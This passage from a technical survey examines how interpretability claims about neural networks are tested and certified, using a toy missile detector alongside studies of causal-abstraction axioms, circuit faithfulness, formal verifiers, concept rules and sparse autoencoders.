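The toy detector shows why reading and replacing are different tests. Suppose the program is the intended algorithm, with threat variable T, and the researcher reads T from h1 as before. To write T back, she sets h1 to 0.5 or 0 and both h2 and h3 to 0. At moonrise the reading is right, since h1 and the program's T are both 0. But when she writes that T back, the alarm stays silent, whereas the unmodified network sounds it. Replacement changes the alarm on 2 percent of inputs spread evenly over the whole range, but never on recordings with no echo above 0.9. The first two axioms test whether a representation is present. The last two come close to testing whether the network uses it, because anything the program leaves out disappears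 when the researcher writes the symbols back.

Palumbo and colleagues check the axioms by counting violations on a sample of inputs, and report a 95 percent upper bound on ε. When there are no violations, this is again the 3/n bound. They regard the four axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Two stricter axioms would require that the program compile back into a network with the same structure or even the same weights, but they leave these for future work.

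Their main example is a transformer trained on 2-SAT, a logic puzzle. The input is a list of clauses such as "a or b" and "b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables, so there were at most 32 choices to try. The network reached 99.76 percent accuracy.

Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the network works by brute force. Its first layer parses the symbols into clauses. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 hidden units matter, and most of these become active when particular choices of true and false satisfy the formula. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of the 34 is active enough. The table gives their upper bounds on the percentage of formulas that violate each axiom.

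| Axiom | Reading the clauses | Trying the choices | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004 | 18.2 | 1.3 |
| Component equivalence | 0.004 | 18.2 | 0.4 |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Component replaceability | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The first column shows a small gap between the information that can be read from a layer and the information the rest of the network uses. In all 80,000 test formulas, the researchers could read the right clauses from the first layer. But when they replaced that layer's output with the clauses alone, up to 4.2 percent of the answers changed, so the rest of the network was also responding to something besides the clauses.

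The middle column has the opposite problem. The explanation mispredicts the state of the 34 units for up to 18.2 percent of formulas, yet replacing that state hardly affects the answers. A simpler explanation of the same units mispredicted their state more often, for up to 30.9 percent of formulas, but changed at most 0.3 percent of the answers. Someone who looked only at outputs would have preferred the simpler, less accurate explanation.

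The researchers also had to boost the replacement's active units, counting a unit as active above 0.5 but writing it back with a value of 2. Without this boost, the bound on changed answers rose to about 25 percent. They suggest that the real network often adds up several moderately active units, which their program represents as single units switching on. This simplification seems reasonable for understanding the network, but it would be a poor basis for a safety certificate.

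To show why checking one stage at a time isn't enough, the researchers deliberately garbled 1 percent of the clauses in the program's first step. The final answer's prefix score rose from 1.3 to 3.2 percent, but its component scores did not change, because component tests start from the network's own activations.

The choice of symbols also affects the result. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a published explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. They found no violations when they treated intermediate values that led to the same later behaviour as equal. When they instead rounded one stage's values to one decimal place, the equivalence axioms failed completely.

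One result holds for every possible formula, not just the ones tested. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each position draws on earlier ones. Palumbo and colleagues calculated limits on attention directly from the first layer's weights, and showed that in every clause after the first, most of the second symbol's attention goes to its own clause. The result is modest because it covers only one part of a small network.

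### Testing a network against a specification

Palumbo and colleagues started with a trained network and worked out what it did. In 2026 Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, started with the algorithm. Theorists had written a short program for adding 1 to a binary number in a language designed to describe what transformers can compute. It has three variables for each output digit:

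- the input digit in the same place,
- the carry, which is 1 when every lower digit is 1,
- the output, which is 1 when exactly one of the other two is 1.

Lu and colleagues turned this program into a causal model and tested whether trained transformers implement it. They trained two-layer networks with about 400,000 parameters on numbers of 8 to 24 digits. For each variable, they searched every stage of the network for a single direction along which swapping values between inputs had the predicted effect. They fitted the direction on 2,000 pairs of inputs and scored it on 1,000 other pairs, where guessing would score 0.5.

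For 16-digit numbers, the best scores were 0.98 for the digit, 0.96 for the carry and 0.97 for the output. Each variable scored highest at the stage predicted by the theory. The controls are the most convincing part. When the researchers put a wrong rule for the output into the causal model, the score for that variable fell to 0.52 or 0.54. An untrained network scored about 0.5 on everything. When they tested a network trained to subtract 1 against the program for adding 1, the digit still scored 0.97, as expected, since both tasks need it, while the other two variables fell to chance. This is a much better result than that of Sutter and colleagues, whose flexible map could match untrained language models perfectly.

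Lu and colleagues also found that a direction that is good for reading a variable can be a poor guide to what the network uses. Simple classifiers could read all three variables from the activations with at least 97 percent accuracy, but when the researchers swapped activations along the directions those classifiers had found, the scores were only 0.68 to 0.82.

At 16 digits, the network had memorised its training examples by about step 1,800, but the swaps still scored near 0.5. The scores rose above 0.95 between steps 12,500 and 18,600, and over the same period the network began to get new numbers right. Performance on the training examples alone would not have distinguished the memorising network from the later one.

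Lu and colleagues call their method verification, but in the terms used here it is testing. They count a variable as verified if its score is above 0.95. With a threshold of 0.99, only one of the fifteen combinations of variable and length would pass. The carry for 24-digit numbers scores 0.95 after rounding, right at the threshold they used. So a few percent of the swaps come out wrong, even though the networks make no mistakes on their test numbers. Either the directions Lu and colleagues found are slightly off or the networks also use something that the program leaves out, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

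The perfect accuracy also deserves some suspicion, because the test set probably contained no numbers ending in twenty or more ones. Only about one number in a million does, and at 24 digits the test set had about 25,000 random numbers. A network that got every such number wrong would most likely still have scored 100 percent. The swaps cover long carries better, because Lu and colleagues chose pairs of inputs on which the variable differs. For the highest digits, one number in each pair must end in a long run of ones.

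### Scores that depend on the patch

In larger networks, researchers often settle for finding a circuit that supposedly produces one behaviour. They typically score the circuit by patching everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, a score called faithfulness. For example, when a language model must name the person who receives something, faithfulness is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one after patching, as a percentage of that preference before patching.

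In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that circuit faithfulness scores change a great deal with details of the method that look unimportant. A researcher has to decide how finely to divide the network, whether to patch components or the connections between them, what values to insert, and at which words. She also has to decide whether to erase information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one, and whether to patch the circuit or everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all the same choices.

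In the detector, the score depends on the value patched into h2, even when the circuit and input stay the same. The circuit here is h1 alone, and the input is (0.93, 0.2), for which the full output is 0.28. If the engineer patches h2 with zero, the output is 0.13 and the score is 46 percent. If she uses the average value of h2 over all inputs, 0.005, the score is 55 percent. If she uses the value of h2 at moonrise, the output is 0.63 and the score is 225 percent.

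A circuit's faithfulness score can exceed 100 percent. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a score of 3.48, or 348 percent, for one kind of sentence that tends to mislead readers at first, probably because the circuit left out components that counteract the behaviour. Faithfulness therefore can't be read as the share of a behaviour that a circuit explains.

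Miller and colleagues argue that a claim about a circuit should specify the patch used to test it, and they don't recommend one correct method. Inserting an average over many similar sentences removes what varies between the sentences, such as the names, and keeps what they have in common, such as the grammar. A circuit that passes this test has to find the right name, but the rest of the network can still help with the grammar. Inserting zeros instead removes that help. So "this circuit is faithful" is incomplete without the patch, just as "h1 is sufficient" was incomplete without a region and a tolerance.

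### One failure and any number of successes

The moon, at (1, 0), is enough to refute the claim that the alarm relies on h1 alone for every input. No finite number of successful tests could prove that claim. Take any finite set of tests and pick a gap between two neighbouring values of x1. Three more ReLU units can add a spike to the output inside the gap:

s = [ReLU(x1 − a) − 2·ReLU(x1 − a − w) + ReLU(x1 − a − 2w)] / w

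This is zero up to a, rises to 1 at a + w, then returns to zero at a + 2w and stays there. If the spike fits inside the gap, every test of the output and every swap of h1 gives the same result with or without it, but an input in the middle of the gap sets off the alarm. Training is unlikely to produce anything so contrived, but h2 is a milder version, since it does nothing until x1 passes 0.9.

A single counterexample can refute a claim only if the claim is about every input in a region. Palumbo and colleagues' axioms allow a fraction ε of exceptions, so one violation doesn't refute any of them, and evidence for or against them is statistical. The counterexample must also be a state that the claim covers, so setting h1 to 50 would not refute a claim about radar readings.

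Tests can prove more when the engineer knows something about the weights. In the original detector, without the spike, the formula shows that y changes by at most 6 for each unit of x1 and at most 1 for each unit of x2. An engineer could test a grid of points 0.01 apart, which takes 10,201 tests. Every input is then within 0.005 of a tested point in each direction, so its output differs from that point's by at most 0.035. The engineer can then tell whether the alarm sounds for any input whose output isn't close to the threshold, and a finer grid would shrink the range of outputs left uncertain. This is practical because the detector has only two inputs. With a hundred, the same spacing would take more than 10²⁰⁰ tests.

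## Circuits certified by neural network verifiers

A verifier avoids the grid by calculating with ranges of inputs instead of single points. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the missile detector's output depends on h1 alone, within a tolerance of 0.25, for every echo strength x1 from 0 to 0.9 and every closing speed x2 from 0 to 1. She needs to bound y − h1 over that region.

The simplest method is to work out the smallest and largest value that each quantity can take, one layer at a time:

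- x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −1 and 0.9, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.9.
- x1 − 0.9 lies between −0.9 and 0, so h2 is always 0.
- y is h1 + 5·h2, so it also lies between 0 and 0.9.

These interval bounds prove that the output never exceeds 0.9 for any of the infinitely many inputs in this region. They are much less useful for bounding the difference y − h1. The smallest y minus the largest h1 is −0.9, and the largest y minus the smallest h1 is 0.9, so the engineer learns only that the difference lies between −0.9 and 0.9. This calculation treats y and h1 as if they could vary independently. For the difference to reach 0.9, h1 would have to be 0.9 in the formula for y and 0 where it is subtracted from y.

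If she subtracts the formulas before putting in any ranges, h1 cancels, leaving 5·h2. This term is exactly 0 throughout the region, which proves the claim without any tests.

### Straight lines and smaller regions

The cancellation was easy because the same h1 appeared twice. When two separate networks are compared, the unit has two copies, h1 and h1′, and the verifier has to prove that they are equal. Both copies receive the same input, z = x1 + x2 − 1, but interval bounds lose this connection because they keep only the range of each copy.

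A method called linear relaxation keeps part of the connection by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If z can run from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope a between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line never rises above it. Because both lines are formulas in z, parts of them can cancel when the verifier subtracts one copy from the other.

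In the detector, l is −1 and u is 0.9, so the upper line has a slope of 9/19, or about 0.47. If the lower line is parallel to it, h1 and h1′ can differ by at most 0.47. With a lower slope of 0, the bound would be 0.9, no better than before. The tightness of the bound therefore depends on the choice of slopes. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2025, adjusts its bounds step by step to make them as tight as it can (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

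A bound of 0.47 is still above the tolerance of 0.25, so the verifier hasn't proved the claim yet. It next cuts the region into pieces and bounds each piece separately, a method called branch and bound. Here the natural cut is at z = 0, because both copies equal z where z is positive and 0 where z is negative. The difference is 0 in each piece, so the claim holds for the whole region. In a larger network, the verifier may need many cuts, and it stops cutting a piece once the bounds are tight enough to prove the claim there.

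If x1 can go up to 1, h2 can reach 0.1 and the difference can reach 0.5. The claim is then false, so no amount of cutting will bring the bound down to 0.25. A verifier that searches for counterexamples could return (1, 0), which is the moonrise, even if the engineer never thought of the moon. For the detector, a verifier can therefore do the narrower job that Smith's argument about specifications left open.

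She has to choose the tolerance carefully. The claim "within 0.25" is true for x1 up to 0.95, but that region includes the input (0.93, 0.2). At that input, y and h1 differ by only 0.15, yet y sets off the alarm but h1 alone would not.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if it can also prove every true property, given enough time. Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. The ranges they give contain every output the network can produce, but may also contain outputs it can't, so a failed proof may only mean that the bounds were too loose.

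Branch and bound can make a verifier complete for ReLU networks, because a ReLU is linear once the sign of its input is known. But each ReLU whose input can have either sign may double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023) called complete verification practically infeasible for this reason and used incomplete verifiers. The leading tools now combine fast bounds with branch and bound and stop at a time limit, so they can return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown".

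### What verifiers can handle

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives a rough idea of how large a network these tools can handle. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing leads to a low score. Kaulen and colleagues list seven ranked tools for 2025, with 16 main sets of problems and 9 additional ones. For 2026, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems on 553 networks, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). α,β-CROWN came first again.

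The largest network in the 2026 competition, which classifies photographs, had 138 million parameters. The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on its type and on the size of the input region, and this network's problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 inputs. The two vision transformers, which use the same general design as language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The team that supplied them made them small because transformers are hard to verify. Each could classify about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and the problems allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255.

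The competition also shows some ways a verifier's answer can be wrong. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it, but if no tool finds a counterexample to a false claim, nobody will notice a faulty proof of it. One entrant, SobolBox, reports some properties as true after sampling the network's outputs, and its author describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. Second place in 2026 went to vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. A tool's ranking is not evidence that its code is free of errors, whether people wrote it by hand or with an AI assistant.

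Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas networks run on computers that round. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be counted as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to stay exactly within the limits, but Ladner and colleagues concede that this doesn't settle cases very close to the boundary. Rounding is less likely to affect a certificate with a wide margin, such as a proved difference of 0 against a tolerance of 0.25.

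Until 2026, the competition's standard format also made it hard to state properties that involve two networks, such as claims about circuits, which compare part of a network with the whole.

### Running a circuit beside its network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, solved this problem by joining the circuit to the full network. They feed the same input to the full network and to a copy in which everything outside the circuit is fixed at a constant value, such as zero. The joined network outputs both results, and the verifier bounds the difference between them. Hadad and colleagues call this a siamese encoding, and the verifier can process it as one ordinary network. The comparison of h1 with h1′ was a small example.

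Write G for the full network, C for the circuit, and Z for a set of inputs made up of small neighbourhoods around a few chosen examples. The circuit is input-robust if

|C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where C(z) is the output with everything outside the circuit held at the chosen constants. This is the same claim as "h1 is sufficient over R within δ", except that the constants need not be zero.

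Their second definition deals with the problem that Miller and colleagues found, which is that a circuit's score depends on the values a researcher patches into the rest of the network. It requires the circuit to pass for a whole range of patches. The input stays at one of the chosen examples, x, while the outside components take the values they would have on some other input z. The circuit is patching-robust if

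|C(x, with outside values from z) − G(x)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

To check this, the joined network needs two inputs. The full network runs on z and supplies the values outside the circuit, while the circuit runs on x. A version with three copies can check both kinds of robustness together.

In the detector example, suppose the circuit is h1 and the input x is the missile at (0.8, 0.9). If Z contains only echoes up to 0.9, the patched h2 is always 0 and the circuit has no error. If Z contains every possible input, the patch can come from the moonrise, and the error can reach 0.5. A certificate that covers all of Z therefore removes the need to choose a particular patch.

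However, patching-robustness can be too easy to satisfy when Z is small. Let x be the moonrise at (1, 0), and let Z contain every possible input within 0.02 of it. Throughout Z, h2 lies between 0.08 and 0.1, so the patched output stays within 0.1 of the true output. The circuit h1 therefore passes at a tolerance of 0.25, as does an empty circuit, even though h2 alone causes this alarm. The test shows only that small variations in the rest of the network don't matter here, not that the rest of the network contributes nothing. Patching with zeros would expose the failure, because the output would drop from 0.5 to 0.

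In practice, one of Hadad and colleagues' runs produced an empty circuit that passed the combined test, and they left it out of their results.

### How tested circuits compare with certified ones

Hadad and colleagues tested their method on four small image networks. Three classify images: handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway (TaxiNet). The components are single units in the digit network and filters in the other three. A filter is a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the picture.

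The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and moves from the last layers to the first, removing each component if the remaining circuit still passes a test. The ordinary version tests whether the circuit agrees with the network on three example images. In the certified version, the verifier must prove that they agree throughout a neighbourhood of each image. Hadad and colleagues repeated this for at least 100 groups of images per network, finding a separate circuit for each group. They then used the verifier to check whether the ordinary circuits also agreed with the network throughout the same neighbourhoods.

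| Network | Components | Average size, ordinary | Average size, certified | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were robust in 100 percent of cases. The search guaranteed this by removing a component only when the verifier had proved that the circuit would stay robust without it. The failure rate of the ordinary circuits is more informative. Most of them disagreed with the network on some image almost indistinguishable from one of the three examples, though they took less than half a second to find and were somewhat smaller than the certified ones.

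The comparison is slightly biased in favour of certification, because the ordinary method checked only the three images and not the inputs around them. A quick search for nearby inputs that break the circuit, run at each step, might have removed much of the difference with far less computation, though it would not have produced a guarantee. Hadad and colleagues did not include such a search in the comparison.

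The size of the gap also depends on what "agree" means. In the main experiment, a circuit agreed with the network if it changed the score for the correct class by at most 2 for digits and photographs, or at most 5 for traffic signs. A circuit can meet that condition and still pick a different class, just as h1 and y stayed within 0.25 of each other while disagreeing about the alarm. For digits, 73 percent of the ordinary circuits passed when the test was whether the correct class kept half its lead over the runner-up, but 6 percent passed when the test was whether all ten scores stayed within 4 of their original values.

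The second experiment certified robustness to patching, and compared it with the usual practice of patching with zeros or with average activations.

| Network | Robust, zero patching | Robust, average patching | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 | 90 minutes |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 48 minutes |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 | 12 minutes |
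| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 3 minutes |

The percentages for CIFAR-10 are less reliable than the others because they exclude the 31 percent of cases in which the verifier timed out.

For digits, the certified circuits were smaller than those found with zeros, which averaged 20.0 units. When Hadad and colleagues halved the size of the neighbourhoods, the certified circuits shrank to 11.3 units, while those found with zeros stayed about the same. This fits the moonrise example, since a smaller neighbourhood keeps the patched values closer to the real ones and leaves the circuit less to compute.

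Input-robust circuits get larger as the neighbourhood grows. For digits, the average certified circuit had 14.5 of the 34 units when each pixel could change by 0.005, and 28.8 when each could change by 0.05. None of the ordinary circuits were robust at 0.05. For the runway network, doubling the neighbourhood used in the main experiment gave circuits with an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters. A certificate for a circuit that size provides almost no information, because the whole network always matches its own output.

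Some of this growth may come from the verifier rather than the network. Each query had a 45-second limit for branch and bound, and a component stayed in the circuit if the proof didn't finish in time. A faster verifier might find smaller circuits in the same network.

### Four meanings of "smallest"

Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues separate four of them with a toy network whose two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1. Writing ⊕ for exclusive-or, its six components are

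v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0,

and the output is the exclusive-or of all six. Equal values cancel, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the output is simply x2. A circuit passes if it gives x2 for every input.

| Grade | Requirement for a passing circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks it | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 |
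| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The circuit v1, v2, v3 looks minimal if components are removed one at a time. Removing only v2 or only v3 leaves an uncancelled x1 in the other, but removing both leaves v1, which passes. The circuit v2, v4 also passes, because x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2, and it shares no components with v1.

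This network has five subset-minimal circuits: v1 alone, and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. All five are exactly right on every possible input. A perfect certificate and a strong form of minimality therefore don't identify a unique circuit, which agrees with what Méloux and colleagues found by counting.

Stronger grades of minimality require more verifier runs. With n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n runs, while finding a locally minimal circuit can take about n². Subset-minimality is hard to guarantee in general because there are so many groups of components to try. It becomes much easier if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The test is not monotonic for the exclusive-or network, where v1 passes but v1 with v2 fails. When the test is monotonic, a component that cannot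 be removed early in the search cannot be removed later either, so a single pass through the network is enough.

Hadad and colleagues proved that their combined test is monotonic under two conditions. The region that supplies the patches must contain the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs must itself be a state that some single input produces. The second condition is demanding. The detector fails it because h1 reaches 1 only at (1, 1), where h2 is 0.1, so no input gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 together. Hadad and colleagues chose regions that meet the first condition, but they don't show that their digit network meets the second. Their claims about minimality depend on the second condition, though their certificates of agreement don't.

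The search for the smallest passing circuit uses blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components such that any circuit that leaves out all of them fails the test. Every passing circuit must therefore contain at least one component from every blocking set. If the test is monotonic, the smallest collection that meets this requirement is the smallest passing circuit.

In the detector example, the alarm is the test and zeros are the patch. At (0.93, 0.2), the alarm requires both h1 and h2. Each unit is a blocking set by itself, so the smallest circuit contains both. At (1, 0.9), either unit is enough, so the smallest blocking set is the pair, and the smallest circuit is h1 alone or h2 alone. A unit is necessary, in the sense used earlier, when it forms a blocking set by itself. Neither unit is therefore necessary at (1, 0.9), even though each one alone is a smallest circuit.

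Hadad and colleagues applied the method to 50 images of digits. They listed only blocking sets of up to three units, which still took thousands of verifier runs per image. An incomplete list gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. None of the circuits they found was smaller than this limit, and some matched it, so those would be as small as possible if the two conditions hold.

### Proofs that rest on the background

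A certificate of input-robustness is better evidence that a model uses the intended representation than any average score from patching, because it covers the worst input in its region. Sutter and colleagues found that flexible alignment maps could carry out the computation themselves. The certificate also avoids this problem, because the circuit consists of the network's own components and the verifier checks it separately from the search that found it.

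But each of these certificates covers only the neighbourhoods of three images, and the circuit changes with each set of three. The components are also whole units or filters, while information about a concept may lie along a direction that involves many of them. Proving that the output depends on some 66 of 72 filters therefore falls well short of proving that it depends on a particular representation.

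The certificates don't show what a circuit represents, since neither definition refers to anything outside the network. Hadad and colleagues informally examined which parts of one traffic sign influenced a certified circuit, and these were similar to the parts that influenced the full network. This suggests that the circuit copies the network well, but the similarity would be the same if the network relied on the wrong part of the sign.

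Banerjee and colleagues had already looked for this kind of problem in ordinary robustness proofs, which show that a network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. For each unit just before the output layer, the verifier computes a range of possible values. The researchers disconnected as many of these units as they could while the verifier could still prove the property. Very few had to stay connected. For a digit network with ordinary training, the average across 297 proofs was 2.2 of 256 units.

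They then estimated which pixels most affected the most important remaining unit. In networks with ordinary training, the unit responded to the background as well as to the object. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand misleading inputs, removed much of this background response. Training designed to make networks easy to verify removed most of it too, but the unit then also ignored some meaningful parts of the object. Combining the two methods gave the most sensible pictures of which pixels mattered.

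This is fairly weak evidence about how much the proofs depended on the background, because Banerjee and colleagues compared the pictures by eye, and a unit can respond slightly to a background pixel without the proof depending on that pixel. They also checked that a second verifier nearly always picked out the same most important unit, but they left out the networks with ordinary training because the second verifier could prove too little about them.

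The logical point doesn't depend on those pictures, because the detector also illustrates it clearly. The alarm sounds for every input within 0.02 of the missile at (1, 0.9). A verifier can prove this from h2 alone, since 5·h2 is at least 0.4 throughout the neighbourhood and the threshold is 0.25. The engineer would have a valid proof that the alarm works for this missile, but the proof would rely entirely on h2, the unit that sets off the alarm at moonrise.

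## Named features certified by neural network verifiers

The designers require the alarm to sound for approaching missiles, but a proof that the alarm depends on h2 is only about one unit. A verifier works only with numbers, so to write a specification about missiles, an engineer has to link the concept of an approaching missile to a quantity inside the network. Researchers who study image classifiers have used patterns of active units and, later, directions taken from a second model. For language models, they use features from an extra network trained to imitate one part of the model.

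### Patterns of active units

The simplest thing to record about a ReLU unit is whether it is on (above zero) or off (at zero). Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, built specifications from this. A pattern σ lists some units that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the others free. The verifier then tries to prove, for every input x, that

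if x follows σ, then F(x) has property P,

where F(x) is the network's output.

Let P be "no alarm". The pattern "h1 off and h2 off" guarantees P, because y is then 0. Dropping either unit from the pattern would break this guarantee. Just under half of all possible inputs follow the pattern. The detector's designers would like "h1 off" to be enough on its own, since h1 is their unit for a threat, but the moonrise is a counterexample.

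For larger networks, Gopinath and colleagues used recorded activations to learn which patterns of on and off units go with a given output, and a verifier could then check these candidates. A pattern that fixes every unit up to some layer may cover only a few inputs. Patterns within a single later layer cover more, because inputs that look different can produce similar activations there. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool based on the same method and suggests using the patterns to monitor deployed networks. At moonrise, the detector has h1 off and h2 on, which matches neither the certified pattern for silence nor the usual pattern for a missile, so a monitor could refer the reading to a person.

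*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) proposes using patterns instead of the small neighbourhoods of images that most proofs cover. The largest neighbourhood in the 2021 verification competition let each pixel change by up to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two images of the same handwritten digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel, so a certificate for one image never covers another.

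One study listed, for each digit, the network's units that were on for at least 99 percent of that digit's training images and those that were off for at least 99 percent. An image follows the digit's pattern if it turns the first group on and the second group off. A verifier proved that the network classifies every possible image that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of that digit, 959 (84 percent) follow the pattern. When the pattern included only units that were on, or off, for every training image, it was shorter and 1,124 test images followed it, but so did some inputs that the network classifies as other digits. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes a search for the shortest pattern for which the proof still holds.

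Geng and colleagues call their pattern a "candidate machine-checkable definition of digit 1". This overstates the result, because the proof connects the pattern only with the network's own answer. They show one test image that is labelled 7 but fits the verified pattern for 1. They say the label is wrong, and people might well agree, but the proof can't show which digit the image depicts.

### Directions with names

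These patterns don't come with names. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, proposed a formal language in which an engineer can write rules about named concepts, such as

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

This requires wheels to be more strongly present than ears whenever the classifier answers "truck".

To connect the words to the network, Mangal and colleagues used CLIP, a separate model that represents pictures and captions as vectors in one space. A picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of a caption that fits it. The direction for "wheels" is the average of the vectors for several captions about wheels. They fitted a linear map from the classifier's last internal layer to CLIP's space, and measured the strength of a concept in a picture as the cosine of the angle between the mapped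 activations and the concept's direction.

The classifier, a ResNet18 with ten classes, is linear after that layer, so the solver could check each rule within a few seconds. But the proof starts from activations instead of pixels. Mangal and colleagues built boxes around the activations of real images, checked whether the rules held throughout each box, and report that they held only in small regions. For trucks and cars, the researchers divided the images into 21 groups, each with its own box. All the rules held in three of the boxes, but each of those contained only one valid point.

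Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are sound only relative to the map into CLIP's space. In one of their examples, the classifier misclassifies a plane as a ship. CLIP classifies the plane correctly, but the classifier's activations still give "ship" when mapped into CLIP's space. The mapped activations therefore don't always match CLIP's own representation of the picture.

Such a rule can also be true of a concept that the network never uses. For echoes up to 0.9, the detector's alarm sounds only if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.25, so x2 must be above 0.35. A verifier could therefore prove "if the alarm sounds, h3 is above 0.35", although h3 is the idle unit. The proof establishes only that the concept accompanies the answer throughout the region, which is weaker than Mangal and colleagues' suggestion that a classifier that satisfies such rules is right for the "right" reasons.

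### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In a language model, one unit often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active units is hard to interpret. Researchers usually address this by training a second network whose units are easier to name.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, meaning a word or part of a word, and every layer adds something to this list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, it has 768 numbers per token. A sparse autoencoder takes this list, h, and rewrites it in terms of a much larger set of features:

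z = φ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, computes how active each feature is. W_enc is a table of weights, b_enc is a list of constants, and φ is a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, that leaves most features at zero. The second line, the decoder, adds up one fixed direction per feature, each scaled by the feature's activity. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping few features active. One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active for a typical token. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

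A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder but predicts something different. Each layer of a transformer contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately, and a transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, while a transcoder stands in for a step of its computation, so researchers can use it to trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. Transcoders seem to lose little accuracy in exchange. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two at six places in an image-generating model and found that transcoders were about as accurate as autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurate.

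A specification could now mention a feature by its label. An auditor might require the model to refuse any request that activates a feature labelled "cultivating pathogens". But the labelled feature is part of the stand-in network, so the requirement is useful only if the stand-in behaves like the model, including on untested sentences.

### What happens when the wording changes

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, first tested whether the most active features stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. In each sentence, they chose a word with several dictionary senses, then made three kinds of paraphrase. The minor kind replaces one word before the chosen word with a synonym, and the medium kind replaces all the content words before it. For the major kind, a language model rewrites the sentence around the chosen word.

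The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the lists of the 20 most active features before and after. It is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of 20 that share s features have an index of s/(40 − s). The table gives the index for the worst layer of each model.

| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | All synonyms | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
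| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
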